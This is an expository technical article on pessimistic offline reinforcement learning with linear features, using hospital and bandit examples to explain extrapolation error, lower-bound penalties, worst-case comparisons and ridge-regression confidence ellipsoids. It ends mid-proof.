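# Pessimism in Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation: How Uncertainty Bounds Are Built and Where They Fail

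## Learning a policy from a fixed dataset with linear features

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a learner looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over a sequence of decisions. In offline reinforcement learning, which older papers call batch reinforcement learning, the learner has to choose a policy using only a fixed dataset of past decisions and their outcomes, without trying anything new. The policy that looks best may depend on actions that rarely appear in the data. A common remedy is pessimism, ranking the options by a lower bound on their value instead of by the estimated value. When the estimates are linear in a known set of features, the bound can be computed with matrix algebra.

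Offline methods are needed where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that in clinical trials or online education people are part of the environment, and people are hard to simulate accurately. An online algorithm would have to experiment on real patients, and it would make its worst decisions early, when it had the least data. But hospitals keep records that an offline algorithm can learn from. *A Conservative Q-Learning approach for handling distribution shift in sepsis treatment strategies* (2022) is one attempt to learn treatment rules offline, and it starts from the problem that standard algorithms overestimate the value of actions outside the data.

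### Decisions in sequence

The usual model is the episodic Markov decision process (MDP). Each episode lasts H steps, where H is called the horizon. At step h, the decision-maker sees a state s and picks an action a, which earns a reward between 0 and 1 with mean rₕ(s,a). The next state s′ then comes from a distribution Pₕ(·|s,a). Given the current state and action, earlier history does not affect this distribution (the Markov property).

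As an example, suppose a hospital treats an infection in two steps (H = 2). At step 1, the doctor either operates or waits. Operating earns a reward of 1 if it cures the patient and 0 if it does not, and step 2 adds nothing. Waiting earns nothing at step 1, and at step 2 the doctor gives a drug at dose a = 0, ½ or 1, again with a reward of 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise. Nobody at the hospital knows the true cure rates, which are 0.62 for operating and 0.6 − 0.2a for waiting and then giving dose a, so the drug makes a cure less likely.

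A policy π assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to every state at every step. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. The value function Vₕ^π(s) is the expected return from step h onward when starting in state s and following π. Qₕ^π(s,a) is the same quantity when the first action is a and later actions follow π. Since each reward is at most 1, values lie between 0 and H.

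The Bellman backup links one step to the next. It takes a function V of the next state and returns a function of the current state and action:

(BₕV)(s,a) = rₕ(s,a) + E[V(s′)], with s′ distributed as Pₕ(·|s,a).

If V(s′) = maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′), then BₕV is the greedy backup of Q. Value iteration finds the optimal policy by applying greedy backups from the end of the episode to the beginning. It sets the value after step H to zero, then computes Q⋆ₕ = BₕV⋆ₕ₊₁ and V⋆ₕ(s) = maxₐ Q⋆ₕ(s,a) for h = H, H−1, …, 1. In the hospital example, the best choice after waiting is no drug, worth 0.60, so waiting is worth 0.60 at step 1. Operating is worth 0.62, so the optimal policy operates. A policy's suboptimality is the expected return of a comparator policy, here the optimal one, minus the policy's own expected return.

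### The records

So far, we have assumed that the rewards and transition probabilities are known. In the offline setting, the learner instead has K recorded trajectories (sₕ^τ, aₕ^τ, rₕ^τ), with τ running from 1 to K and h from 1 to H. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) assumes only that the data collection process is compliant, meaning that the reward and next state follow the law of the MDP given the recorded state and action. The actions can be chosen in any way. For instance, doctors may change their habits as earlier results arrive. If a single fixed policy chose all the actions, it is called the behaviour policy.

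Suppose the hospital has K = 320 records. Doctors operated on 200 patients and cured 124. They waited with the other 120, of whom 100 got no drug (55 cures) and 20 got the half dose (12 cures). Nobody got the full dose.

A new policy would visit state-action pairs in different proportions from those in the dataset, and might visit some that the dataset lacks. This mismatch is called distribution shift. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists it and limited data coverage as the two basic challenges of learning offline. The shift here comes from the difference between policies, not from a change in the environment such as a new strain of the infection.

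The survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes two stages at which distribution shift causes problems. During training, the algorithm has to estimate the value of actions that the new policy would take and the old one did not. At deployment, the new policy may reach unfamiliar states. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that training evaluates only states that occur in the data, so only the actions can be unfamiliar at that stage.

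### Features in place of a table

Value iteration computes a value for every state-action pair. In the hospital example above, a small table can hold them all. A more realistic patient record might include forty laboratory readings. If each has ten levels, there are 10⁴⁰ possible states, and nearly all of them will never appear in any record. *Linear Function Approximation*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides by Jamieson, puts the number of possible Atari game frames at around 10⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰.

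A feature map φ is a known function that turns each pair (s,a) into a vector of d numbers, with Euclidean norm at most 1 by convention. Each candidate value function has the form φ(s,a)ᵀw for some weight vector w, so learning one requires estimating only d weights, however many states there are. Pairs with similar features get similar estimates, so one patient's record can help predict another's outcome. Jamieson's examples of φ include polynomials of the raw measurements and a neural-network embedding that stays fixed during learning.

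For the hospital example, d = 5 is enough. Three coordinates are indicators for operating, for waiting, and for being at step 2 after an operation. The other two hold (1, a)/√2 for a patient who waited and then got dose a. Even a hundred different doses would share those two coordinates. This sharing is the reason for using features, and it also makes it possible to estimate the value of an untried dose.

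### Fitted value iteration

Importance sampling does without value functions by reweighting the recorded trajectories to resemble those of the new policy. Jiang and Xie explain that it scales badly because the weights are products of H ratios. If the behaviour policy flips a coin between two actions at each step and the new policy is deterministic, only one trajectory in 2ᴴ matches the new policy's actions throughout, or about one in a million for H = 20. Value functions avoid this problem because different action sequences pass through the same states, and information about a state is useful whichever sequence led there.

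Fitted value iteration works backward like value iteration but replaces each backup with a regression. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) calls the linear version least-squares value iteration. The algorithm sets V̂ to zero after step H, then does the following for h = H, …, 1.

1. Give each record the target yₕ^τ = rₕ^τ + V̂ₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁^τ).
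2. Find the weights ŵₕ that minimise Σ_τ (yₕ^τ − φ(sₕ^τ, aₕ^τ)ᵀw)² + λ‖w‖².
3. Set Q̂ₕ(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀŵₕ and V̂ₕ(s) = maxₐ Q̂ₕ(s,a).

The learned policy π̂ takes the action with the largest Q̂ₕ. The λ > 0 term makes this a ridge regression, which has a unique solution even when some feature directions are absent from the data.

The regression at the last step is an ordinary statistical problem because its targets are observed rewards. At every earlier step h, the target also contains V̂ₕ₊₁, an estimate from the regression at step h+1 that is treated as if it were observed data.

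When λ is small enough to ignore, the regression at step 2 fits the line 0.55 + 0.10a to the hospital's records. The line passes through the cure rates of 0.55 and 0.60 at the two recorded doses and extends to the full dose.

| Dose after waiting | Records | Estimated cure rate | True cure rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| ½ | 20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.40 | +0.25 |

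The errors at the recorded doses are ordinary, about one standard deviation each for samples of that size. Extrapolating the line to the full dose produces a larger error of 0.25, which is twice the second error minus the first. Because the true cure rate is linear in the dose, this error comes entirely from noise and the full dose's distance from the data.

The maximum of the three estimates is 0.65, so V̂₂ = 0.65 for every patient who waited, and all 120 of those records enter the step-1 regression with a target of 0.65. This target does not depend on the patients' actual outcomes (67 cures out of 120, or 56%). Waiting now has a higher estimated value than operating, 0.65 against 0.62, so the learned policy waits and gives the full dose. Its true expected return is 0.40, and its suboptimality is 0.22. The decision at step 1 is wrong even though the records contain plenty of both step-1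 actions. If the maximum had included only doses in the records, it would have been 0.60, and the policy would have operated.

Jamieson proves a general bound on how far such errors can build up over a longer horizon. Let ζₕ be the largest gap, over all states and actions, between Q̂ₕ and the true backup BₕV̂ₕ₊₁. Then the suboptimality is at most 2(ζ₁ + … + ζ_H). For the hospital, ζ₁ = 0 and ζ₂ = 0.25, so the bound is 0.50, while the actual loss is 0.22. The more instructive half of the proof is an exact identity: V̂₁ minus the true value of π̂ equals the sum over steps of the expected gap Q̂ₕ − BₕV̂ₕ₊₁ along the trajectories of π̂. In the hospital example, this is 0.65 − 0.40 = 0.25. The expectation is over the state-action pairs that π̂ visits because their estimates are high, so a good average fit on the records is weak evidence that the learned policy is good.

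In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) gave the name "extrapolation error" to unrealistic value estimates for unseen state-action pairs. They note that these errors need not be positive on average, but that maximisation turns them into persistent overestimates. An online learner tends to correct an overestimate by trying the action and observing the result. For example, a hospital that tried the full dose would soon notice that only 40% of patients recovered. An offline learner cannot make this correction because it has only the fixed dataset.

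Their experiments show how bad this can get with neural networks. They trained DDPG, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions, on fixed data from Hopper, a simulated hopping robot. In one condition, a second agent learned from the same transitions as the agent collecting them, and the collector performed much better in every trial. In another, the agent learned from a million transitions collected by a trained expert. It soon drifted to actions unlike the expert's, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

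### The linear MDP

The regression at step h can only succeed if its target is, on average, a linear function of the features. In other words, BₕV̂ₕ₊₁ should be linear in φ, and V̂ₕ₊₁ is an awkward function with a maximum inside it. The linear MDP secures this by an assumption about the environment. For each step h there must be a vector θₕ and d signed measures over states, μₕ = (μₕ⁽¹⁾, …, μₕ⁽ᵈ⁾), all of them unknown to the learner, such that

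Pₕ(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀμₕ(s′) and rₕ(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀθₕ

for every s, a and s′. The standard normalisation adds ‖φ(s,a)‖ ≤ 1 and bounds both ‖θₕ‖ and the total size of μₕ by √d.

Substituting these into the backup gives, for any function V at all,

(BₕV)(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀ(θₕ + Σ_{s′} μₕ(s′)V(s′)),

with an integral in place of the sum when states are continuous. The bracket is a fixed vector of d numbers, so the backup is linear in φ even if V is not. It follows that every policy's Q-function is linear too, as Jin, Wang and colleagues show, with no requirement that the policy itself have any simple form. They also stress that the model is richer than it looks. Each μₕ⁽ⁱ⁾ is an unknown measure over the whole state space, so the transition law can have infinitely many free parameters. Fitted value iteration never estimates them. It needs only the d weights that the bracket works out to.

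The definition is easier to picture in the special case where the coordinates of φ(s,a) are non-negative and sum to 1. Each state-action pair can then be a mixture of d basic types, each with its own distribution over next states and its own mean reward, and φ(s,a) gives the proportions.

The simplest instance is the tabular case, where states and actions are finite and φ has one indicator feature per state-action pair. Then d is the number of pairs, θₕ lists the rewards, μₕ lists the transition probabilities, and every finite MDP qualifies. Nothing learned about one pair generalises to another. With these features, the full dose would have its own coordinate, which is zero in every record. Ridge regression would leave that coordinate's weight at exactly zero, and the learner would never choose the full dose, but the zero is an arbitrary default. Fujimoto and colleagues prove the matching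 result for tabular Q-learning, another value-based algorithm, on a fixed batch. An unseen pair keeps its initial value, so a high initial value would make the same untried dose look attractive.

The hospital problem with five features is also a linear MDP, and fitted value iteration still chose the worst treatment available. The linear MDP assumption removes the error from fitting the wrong kind of function, but it doesn't make up for missing data.

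A linear MDP satisfies two weaker assumptions. Linear Bellman completeness requires only that greedy backups of linear functions be linear, and all-policy realizability requires only that every policy's value function be linear. Che (2025) notes in *A Tutorial* that neither assumption implies the other.

### Notation

Papers on the linear case mostly share the following symbols. The easiest to misread is Λₕ, because some papers define it as an average over the data. Here it is a sum, so it grows as records are added.

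| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| K | Number of trajectories in the dataset |
| H | Horizon, the number of steps in an episode |
| d | Number of features |
| φ(s,a) | Feature vector of a state-action pair, of length at most 1 |
| λ | Ridge regularisation parameter, greater than zero |
| Λₕ | Covariance matrix at step h: the sum of φφᵀ over the K records at that step, plus λ times the identity |
| β | Scaling factor that multiplies √(φᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ) to give the penalty Γₕ(s,a), the amount a pessimistic method subtracts from an estimated value |

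## Pessimism: choosing by a lower bound on value

Suppose a learner must choose one of 101 actions using a record of past rewards. This is a multi-armed bandit, an MDP with one state and one step, whose actions are called arms. One arm has a mean reward of 0.6 and 400 recorded pulls. The other 100 arms each have a mean reward of 0 and one recorded pull. Every reward includes Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.

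The estimate for the good arm has a standard error of 0.05, so it is close to 0.6. Each of the other estimates is a single noisy reward, equally likely to be above or below zero, but the largest of 100 such draws averages about 2.5. The greedy rule takes the arm with the highest estimate, so it almost always picks a worthless arm and loses 0.6 in expected reward, and more pulls of the good arm would not change this.

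A pessimistic rule first subtracts from each arm's estimate a width that shrinks as the arm's number of pulls, N, grows. The average of N rewards differs from the arm's mean by more than t/√N with probability at most 2exp(−t²/2). Summing this bound over k arms and setting the total equal to δ gives t = √(2 log(2k/δ)), which is about 4.1 for k = 101 and δ = 0.05. So with probability at least 95%, all 101 means lie within 4.1/√N of their estimates.

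| Arm | Pulls | Typical estimate | Width | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good arm | 400 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Luckiest of the other 100 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.1 | −1.6 |

The good arm now has the highest lower bound. A worthless arm would need a single reward of about 4.5 to beat it, which happens in roughly one dataset in 2,500.

### Where the loss comes from

The greedy rule fails here even though every estimate is unbiased. If we chose an arm before seeing the data, its estimate would have zero expected error. But the greedy rule picks an arm partly because the error in its estimate is large and positive. Jin and colleagues call this dependence between the policy and the errors spurious correlation, and they separate it from two other sources of suboptimality.

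Their decomposition covers any number of steps. Define the evaluation error as

ιₕ(s,a) = (BₕV̂ₕ₊₁)(s,a) − Q̂ₕ(s,a),

which is positive where the estimate is too low. For a learned policy π̂ and a comparator π†, the suboptimality is exactly the sum of three terms:

- spurious correlation, −Σₕ E_π̂[ιₕ(sₕ,aₕ)]
- intrinsic uncertainty, Σₕ E_π†[ιₕ(sₕ,aₕ)]
- optimisation error, Σₕ E_π†[Q̂ₕ(sₕ,π†) − Q̂ₕ(sₕ,π̂)]

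Here Q̂ₕ(s,π) is the average of Q̂ₕ(s,a) over the actions that π takes in s, and the subscript on E is the policy that generates the trajectory.

The decomposition comes from adding and subtracting V̂₁, the learner's own estimate of its policy's value. The difference V̂₁ − V₁^π̂ is the sum of overestimates along the learned policy's trajectories, by the identity that Jamieson uses, and this sum is the spurious correlation. The remaining difference, V₁^π† − V̂₁, can be expanded one step at a time. At step h, the comparator's value exceeds V̂ₕ(s) by the average of Qₕ^π† − Q̂ₕ over the comparator's actions, plus Q̂ₕ(s,π†) − Q̂ₕ(s,π̂). Qₕ^π† − Q̂ₕ is ιₕ plus the expected difference in value at the next state. Expanding that next-state difference in the same way until the end of the episode gives the intrinsic uncertainty and the optimisation error.

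The comparator does not depend on the data, so intrinsic uncertainty does not come from selecting actions whose values happen to be overestimated. Optimisation error is zero or negative when π̂ is greedy for Q̂ₕ. The table shows the decomposition for typical estimates in the bandit and for the hospital records, with the best policy as the comparator.

| Case | Spurious correlation | Intrinsic uncertainty | Optimisation error | Suboptimality |
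|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, greedy rule | 2.5 | 0 | −1.9 | 0.6 |
| Hospital, fitted value iteration | 0.25 | 0 | −0.03 | 0.22 |
| Bandit, pessimistic rule | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

In both greedy cases, the estimate for the best policy was accurate. The whole loss came from overestimating something else.

### The general guarantee

Let B̂ₕV̂ₕ₊₁ be the learner's estimate of the backup BₕV̂ₕ₊₁, such as the regression fit φᵀŵₕ. A penalty Γ is a valid bound if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

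|(B̂ₕV̂ₕ₊₁)(s,a) − (BₕV̂ₕ₊₁)(s,a)| ≤ Γₕ(s,a) for every s, a and h at once.

In the bandit, each arm has its own indicator feature, so the elliptical norm √(φᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ) equals 1/√(N + λ). The width 4.1/√N is therefore the linear penalty with β = 4.1 and λ = 0.

Pessimistic value iteration (PEVI) adds a subtraction to fitted value iteration. At each step, it computes Q̄ₕ = B̂ₕV̂ₕ₊₁ − Γₕ, clips the result to the interval from 0 to H − h + 1 to obtain Q̂ₕ, and makes π̂ greedy with respect to Q̂ₕ. Jin and colleagues prove that whenever a valid bound holds,

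V₁^π†(s₁) − V₁^π̂(s₁) ≤ 2 Σₕ E_π†[Γₕ(sₕ,aₕ)].

The theorem covers the optimal policy, and Jiang and Xie give a version for any comparator policy. The theorem applies to every MDP, linear or not, provided that the penalty is available.

The proof bounds the three terms one at a time. Validity means that the estimated backup is off by at most Γₕ in either direction. After subtracting Γₕ, Q̄ₕ is therefore at most the true backup BₕV̂ₕ₊₁ and at least BₕV̂ₕ₊₁ − 2Γₕ. Clipping preserves both facts. The true backup lies between 0 and H − h + 1, because rewards are at most 1 and V̂ₕ₊₁ is at most H − h. The upper clip therefore never acts, and the lower clip only raises negative values to zero, which is still no higher than the true backup. Hence

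0 ≤ ιₕ(s,a) ≤ 2Γₕ(s,a) everywhere.

The spurious correlation is at most zero because ιₕ is never negative, and the optimisation error is at most zero because π̂ is greedy. That leaves only the intrinsic uncertainty, which is at most twice the penalty summed along the comparator's path. The factor of 2 arises because the estimate for the comparator's action may already be too low by Γₕ before the algorithm subtracts another Γₕ.

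The same argument shows that V̂₁ is at most the true value of π̂. This gives the learner a lower bound on the return of the policy it is about to deploy, which fitted value iteration does not provide.

For the bandit, the guarantee limits the loss in value to 2 × 0.205 = 0.41. Choosing any arm other than the good one would lower the value by 0.6, so the pessimistic rule must choose the good arm whenever the bounds hold. The 100 poorly sampled arms affect the guarantee only through the logarithm in the width.

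Being free to choose the comparator matters when the best policy is missing from the data. Suppose one of the arms with a single pull had a mean of 0.9. The guarantee against that arm is 8.2, which is useless. The guarantee against the arm with 400 pulls is still 0.41, and that arm's mean is 0.3 below the best, so the loss relative to the best arm is at most 0.3 + 0.41 = 0.71.

### Dropping the premises

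The bounds must hold at every state, action and step simultaneously. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals, which have a width of 1.96/√N, are each correct 95% of the time, but the rule selects the largest lower bound, which tends to come from an interval that failed. With these intervals, the good arm's lower bound is about 0.50, while the luckiest worthless arm's is typically 2.5 − 1.96, or about 0.55, so the rule selects a worthless arm in about half of all datasets.

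The penalty must protect against overestimates at every state-action pair, because the learned policy might visit any of them. It needs to protect against underestimates only at the pairs the comparator policy visits.

A valid bound is also not enough on its own. Subtracting 4.1 from every arm's estimate gives a valid lower bound, since 4.1 is at least 4.1/√N for any number of pulls N. But it leaves the ranking unchanged, so the rule again picks a worthless arm. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee weakens from 0.41 to 8.2. The penalty has to be small on the states and actions the comparator visits, which requires data there and an error bound that tightens with that data.

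If π̂ is not greedy on the penalised values, optimisation error can be positive. A learner that computed the lower bounds correctly but acted on the raw estimates would choose an arm with a lower bound of −1.6 over one with 0.4. Its optimisation error would be the difference, 2.0, and the other two terms would add up to −1.4, so its loss would still be 0.6. Small departures from greedy choice do little harm. If the chosen action's penalised value is always within ε of the highest, the bound on the loss grows by at most Hε.

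Larger failures can arise when the policy must come from a restricted class, such as neural networks whose weights affect all states. Improving the action in one state may then worsen the action in another. The right trade-off depends on how often the comparator visits each state, which the learner does not know. Jiang and Xie describe computationally efficient learning with such policy classes as an open problem.

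### Greedy and optimistic rules in the worst case

An upper bound on the loss does not establish that pessimism is better than other rules. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested that claim for bandits with a fixed number of pulls nᵢ for each arm. They compared rules that choose the arm with the largest value of

μ̂ᵢ + α/√nᵢ,

where μ̂ᵢ is the average observed reward. A negative α gives a pessimistic rule, α = 0 the greedy rule, and a positive α an optimistic rule of the kind that online learners use to encourage exploration.

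They compare rules by the minimax criterion, which ranks rules by their largest expected loss over all bandits with the given counts. By this criterion, the three kinds of rule perform equally well up to a logarithmic factor. Let b be the width multiplier, so that with high probability every arm's estimated mean is within b/√nᵢ of its true mean. If α lies between −b and b, each arm's score is within 2b/√n_min of its true mean, where n_min is the smallest count. The chosen arm is then at most 4b/√n_min worse than the best one, whatever the sign of α. No rule can guarantee a loss below a constant times 1/√n_min, because the least-sampled arm might be the best one.

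*The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has a similar result for finite MDPs with discounted rewards. Its pessimistic algorithm plans in the least favourable model consistent with the data and has the same sample-complexity bound as the plug-in method, which plans in the estimated model as if it were correct.

Despite the tie, the rules can perform very differently on particular problems. In the bandit example with the means swapped, the arm with 400 pulls has mean 0 and the 100 arms with one pull each have mean 0.6. The well-sampled arm now has a lower bound of about −0.2, while the highest lower bound among the others is about 0.6 + 2.5 − 4.1 = −1.0. Pessimism therefore picks the arm with mean 0, while the greedy and optimistic rules pick an arm with mean 0.6.

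To see how often optimism would beat pessimism, Xiao and colleagues consider k arms with distinct means, where a random set of m arms has unlimited data and each of the others has been pulled once. The regret bound for optimism is better than the one for pessimism only if the m well-sampled arms are the m worst. This has probability ½ with two arms and m = 1, and 1/252 with ten arms and m = 5. The same pattern appeared in their simulations, where pessimism and optimism each won on half of the two-armed instances, and the share of instances on which pessimism was the best of the three rules approached 1 as the number of arms grew.

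This favours pessimism, assuming the well-sampled arms are a random selection. The case would be stronger if the behaviour policy tended to choose good actions, and would reverse if the policy systematically avoided them.

Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule does nearly as well as the best reasonable rule on every instance. Their proof uses two bandits with two arms each, identical except that the better arm is arm 1 in one and arm 2 in the other. A rule that slightly favours arm 1 can stay minimax optimal up to a constant. It makes exponentially fewer mistakes than a neutral rule when arm 1 is better, and more when arm 2 is. Because no rule can favour both arms, the ratio between a rule's loss and the best achievable loss on the same instance grows without limit as data accumulate. Xiao and colleagues see this as challenging earlier claims, including those of Jin and colleagues, that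 pessimism is optimal.

### A criterion that favours pessimism

Xiao and colleagues then used a different, weighted criterion, which divides the loss on each instance by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value when that arm's identity is known. For the pessimistic rule, this ratio never exceeds a constant times √(log n), where n is the total number of pulls. For some sequences of datasets, the ratios for the greedy and optimistic rules grow faster than any multiple of √(log n).

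The standard error of the best arm's estimate roughly measures this difficulty. It is 0.05 in the original bandit, where the greedy rule's loss of 0.6 is 12 times as large. In the swapped bandit it is 1, so the pessimistic rule's loss of 0.6 is less than one standard error.

The criterion does not settle which rule to use, because it allows a loss precisely when the best arm has little data. Xiao and colleagues describe the result as a characterisation of pessimism. It identifies what a user has to want to prefer the pessimistic rule, namely a small loss whenever the data contain enough about the best arm, even if that means missing good arms that the data barely cover. That preference is natural for a hospital that already has a decent treatment on record, but less so if every treatment on record works badly.

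### Worst-case return and worst-case regret

The minimax comparison measures regret, the gap between the best policy's return and the chosen policy's. A pessimistic rule instead maximises the lowest return consistent with the data. If the environment were known, maximising return would also minimise regret, because the best return would be a constant. Under uncertainty, the two goals can differ because the best return varies across plausible environments.

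Jiang and Xie illustrate this with two arms whose confidence intervals have the same centre but different lengths. Suppose arm 1's mean lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and arm 2's between 0.1 and 0.9.

| Choice | Lowest possible return | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Arm 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Either arm with probability ½ | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Arm 1's regret is largest when its mean is 0.4 and arm 2's is 0.9. Arm 2's regret is largest when its mean is 0.1 and arm 1's is 0.6. Maximising the worst-case return selects arm 1, whereas minimising the worst-case regret selects the coin flip, which gives up some guaranteed return for a chance of choosing the better arm in either case.

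Neither objective follows from the data. Xiao and colleagues cite Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 theorem that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, including aversion to uncertainty, will maximise worst-case expected utility. This justifies pessimism for people who accept the axioms. Jiang and Xie advise analysing an algorithm under the performance measure it was built for. On that view, the minimax tie is weaker evidence against pessimism than it first appears.

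A third objective, due to Bhardwaj and colleagues, maximises the worst-case improvement over a fixed reference policy. In the two-arm example, someone already using arm 2 would keep using it, since switching to arm 1 could lose 0.5. The learned policy is never worse than the reference as long as the true environment is among those considered plausible. A hospital might want this assurance before changing its treatment rules.

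### Data from an expert

If the data come mostly from someone who already acts well, the learner could copy that person. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, asked whether pessimism can match copying on such data without knowing where the data came from. They measure how close the data are to an expert's by C⋆, the smallest number such that the optimal policy visits no state-action pair more than C⋆ times as often as the data distribution does. Pure expert data have C⋆ = 1. In a bandit, C⋆ is one divided by the probability that the data collector chose the best arm.

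The greedy rule can fail even when the data are close to expert data. For any dataset size of at least 500 pulls, there is a bandit with C⋆ of at most 1.1 on which the greedy rule's expected loss is nearly 0.3. The pessimistic rule's expected loss after N pulls is at most of order √(C⋆/N), ignoring logarithmic factors. No method can improve on that rate when C⋆ is 2 or more.

When C⋆ is below 2, copying the most-played arm does much better, but above 2 it can fail completely. Below 2, the best arm accounts for more than half of the pulls on average, and the probability of choosing the wrong arm falls exponentially in N. For C⋆ = 1.5 and N = 100, the expected loss is at most 0.003. In the example with 101 arms, the good arm received 400 of the 500 pulls, so this rule would have found it without using the rewards.

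Widening the penalty moves the pessimistic rule towards copying, because the choice then depends more on the number of pulls than on the estimates, while narrowing it moves the rule towards greedy choice. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single width is optimal for both small and large C⋆. A width large enough to give an exponentially small loss at C⋆ = 1.5 makes the loss at C⋆ = 6 shrink more slowly than 1/√N. In their abstract, they say that pessimism achieves the faster rate of 1/N on nearly expert data in every setting they study, but their theorem for plain bandits guarantees only √(C⋆/N).

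The 1/N rate does appear once there are two or more states. In a contextual bandit, a random state arrives before each one-step decision. With S states, the pessimistic rule's expected loss is at most of order

√(S(C⋆ − 1)/N) + S/N,

again ignoring logarithms, and no method can do better at any value of C⋆. On pure expert data, only S/N remains, which matches copying. The exponential advantage of copying disappears because some states may never occur in the records, and a learner has nothing to copy there.

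Nearly the same result holds for MDPs with longer horizons. Ignoring factors that depend on the horizon, the pessimistic algorithm's loss is of order S/N when C⋆ is within 1/N of 1, and of order √(SC⋆/N) otherwise. The best known lower bound has C⋆ − 1 where the second rate has C⋆, so a gap remains when the data are close to expert behaviour but not almost identical to it. Rashidinejad and colleagues conjecture that pessimistic value iteration achieves the rate in the lower bound, and they confirm this for a variant of the algorithm on one simple episodic example.

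## The covariance matrix and the error of a linear estimate

In a bandit, the width of an arm's confidence interval depends on how often that arm appears in the records. With features, a learner also has to evaluate actions that never appear, so a count is not enough. The learner instead uses the covariance matrix Λ, which combines all the records to bound the error for any feature vector.

Consider a single regression whose targets are observed rewards, as at the last step of an episode. (At earlier steps the targets contain values estimated from the same data, which calls for a further argument.) Record i, for i = 1, …, n, has a feature vector φᵢ and a reward

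yᵢ = φᵢᵀw⋆ + ηᵢ,

where w⋆ is an unknown vector of d weights and ηᵢ is noise with mean zero.

### Noise and shrinkage

Ridge regression picks the w that minimises Σᵢ(yᵢ − φᵢᵀw)² + λ‖w‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

ŵ = Λ⁻¹ Σᵢ φᵢyᵢ, with Λ = Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ + λI.

Setting λ = 1 has the same effect as adding one invented record with a reward of zero along each axis. These records make Λ invertible and pull the estimates towards zero.

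To separate the two kinds of error, write z = Σᵢ φᵢηᵢ for the accumulated noise. Substituting the model for yᵢ gives Σᵢ φᵢyᵢ = (Λ − λI)w⋆ + z, so the error at a feature vector φ is

φᵀŵ − φᵀw⋆ = φᵀΛ⁻¹z − λφᵀΛ⁻¹w⋆.

The term with z is noise. The term with λ is bias, and it depends on the true weights and not on luck.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that |φᵀΛ⁻¹u| ≤ √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) · √(uᵀΛ⁻¹u) for any vector u. Applying it with u = z and again with u = λw⋆ gives

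|φᵀŵ − φᵀw⋆| ≤ √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) · (√(zᵀΛ⁻¹z) + λ√(w⋆ᵀΛ⁻¹w⋆)).

Every eigenvalue of Λ is at least λ, so the last term is at most √λ‖w⋆‖. If ‖w⋆‖ ≤ W, then the error is at most β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where β is √λW plus a high-probability bound on √(zᵀΛ⁻¹z). Only the elliptical norm √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) depends on φ, so the same β works for all feature vectors at once.

The same bound describes a region for the weights. It holds for every φ exactly when w⋆ lies in the set

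{w : (w − ŵ)ᵀΛ(w − ŵ) ≤ β²}.

This is an ellipsoid centred on ŵ. Its axes point along the eigenvectors of Λ, and each half-axis has length β divided by the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue, so the ellipsoid is short in directions with many records and long in directions with few. The smallest value of φᵀw inside it is φᵀŵ − β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), which is the penalised estimate. Chandak, Kitamura and Tan (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits*, compute the pessimistic action this way, scoring each action by the weights in the ellipsoid that give it the lowest value.

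### An example with two features

Suppose there are 100 records with feature vector (1, 0) and 4 with (0, 1), and λ = 1. Then Λ = diag(101, 5). *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form, diag(1 + n₁, …, 1 + n_d), when each action has its own axis.

| Feature vector | φᵀΛ⁻¹φ | Elliptical norm | Equivalent number of records |
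|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.010 | 0.10 | 101 |
| (0, 1) | 0.200 | 0.45 | 5 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | 0.105 | 0.32 | 9.5 |

The last column is 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) and includes the invented record. No real record lies on the diagonal, but the diagonal's norm is smaller than axis 2's because half of its squared length lies on axis 1, which is well covered. Nearly all of the diagonal's uncertainty comes from axis 2. A million records on axis 1 would reduce its norm only from 0.324 to 0.316, while four more on axis 2 would reduce it to 0.246.

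### The self-normalised bound

It remains to bound √(zᵀΛ⁻¹z). The standard assumption is that the noise is conditionally σ-sub-Gaussian, which means that

E[exp(tηᵢ)] ≤ exp(t²σ²/2) for every number t,

where the expectation is conditional on the earlier records and the current features. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ qualifies, and so does any mean-zero noise confined to an interval of length 2σ.

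Under this assumption, Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

zᵀΛ⁻¹z ≤ σ²[log(det Λ/λᵈ) + 2 log(1/δ)].

They call the bound self-normalised because Λ, which sets the scale for z, comes from the same feature vectors as z. Adding the bias term gives

β = σ√(log(det Λ/λᵈ) + 2 log(1/δ)) + √λW.

The proof has to cope with a data collector who chooses features in response to earlier noise. For a fixed vector u, define

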